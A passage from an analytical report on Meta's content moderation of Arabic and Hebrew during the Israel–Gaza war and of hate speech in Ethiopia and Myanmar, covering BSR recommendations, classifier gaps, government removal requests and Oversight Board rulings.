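The most useful change for Arabic speakers is probably a system launched in November 2024 that identifies a post's dialect and sends the post to a reviewer likely to understand it. Meta expects fewer errors and a better response to sudden surges, but its update doesn't include error rates from before and after the launch. If BSR was right that the classifier had learned reviewers' mistakes, better reviewing should eventually improve the classifier, provided Meta retrains it on the new decisions.

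"Fully implemented" overstates Meta's progress on some of the 16 recommendations. The update counts partial implementation as "complete," and Meta had promised to implement three of the 16 only in part. One of these was to work out how many Hebrew and Arabic reviewers Meta needs for emergencies. Meta (2024) marked it complete but said its approach remained unchanged, although the company did add Hebrew moderators after October 2023. The 16 also include the Hebrew classifier.

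Meta dropped the recommendation to track hate by target group, such as antisemitic or anti-Arab content, citing limited resources and other priorities. It had warned in 2022 that such tracking was difficult and could involve profiling. But without it, nobody can measure whether attacks on Jews or Arabs rise during a war, or whether the classifiers miss more of one than the other. BSR, for example, could not tell from Meta's data whether antisemitic content increased in May 2021. Having people label a random sample of posts by target would avoid most of the profiling problem, since it doesn't require knowing anyone's religion or ethnicity.

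Meta still doesn't publish how much content it removes at governments' request. Human Rights Watch cites press reports that Israeli prosecutors sent platforms 9,500 requests in the first weeks of the war, almost 60% of them to Meta, and that the platforms complied with 94% of the requests. Outsiders can mistake these removals for classifier errors, and only Meta can tell the two apart.

Campaigners reject the idea that Meta has largely solved the problem. Organisations that signed a letter published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) criticised insufficient action and disproportionate removals of content about Palestine. Nadim Nashif, 7amleh's director, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta was doing something about anti-Arab hate speech in Hebrew, "but it's not very effective". These groups clearly take a side in the dispute, and the complaints they rely on aren't a random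 sample.

Internal Meta documents support their criticism of the Hebrew data. *Israel/OPT* (Paul, 2024), a Guardian report based on those documents, found that Meta had a system for measuring the precision of its enforcement in Arabic but no equivalent for Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways to check Hebrew enforcement, including audits by Hebrew speakers. The documents also show that reviewers had to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but could leave up "boycott Arab stores", so even a classifier that applied these rules perfectly would treat the groups differently.

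The Oversight Board later found, in *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024), that three posts containing the Palestinian slogan didn't break Meta's rules on hate speech, incitement or dangerous organisations. A classifier that flags the phrase wherever it appears would therefore catch some posts that Meta's rules allow.

Meta's general policy has also moved away from the low thresholds of 2023. In January 2025 it announced that its systems would need much higher confidence before removing content, and that it would wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations. This should reduce wrongful removals, but it also shifts work to the people under attack, who must find and report the comments, as the users who complained about "Make Gaza a parking lot" did.

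### Ethiopia and Myanmar

The main complaint in these two countries is that Facebook left incitement online. Amnesty International alleged in 2023 that Meta had contributed directly to human rights abuses in Ethiopia by allowing hate speech against Tigrayans, according to JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023). Abrham Meareg and others sued Meta in Kenya. Meareg's father was shot dead in 2021 after hostile Facebook posts about him. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether Meta was responsible.

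In 2018, United Nations investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. Facebook accepted that year that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

Adjusting a threshold would have done little in either country without a classifier that worked in the language of the comments. Meta reportedly had too little Hebrew data for Instagram comments, even though Hebrew is spoken in a rich country with a large technology industry. Tigrinya and Burmese are much harder cases. The labelled Tigrinya datasets described earlier came out in 2025, more than two years after the war in Tigray ended.

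A platform can take some measures without understanding the language. In May 2021 Meta temporarily reduced the visibility of heavily reshared content in Israel and Palestine, whatever it was about. In October 2023 it changed the default settings in the region so that fewer strangers could comment on people's posts. Such measures also slow down news and warnings, which people in a war need quickly. But they affect speakers of every language in the same way, and a company can switch them on before anyone has labelled a comment.
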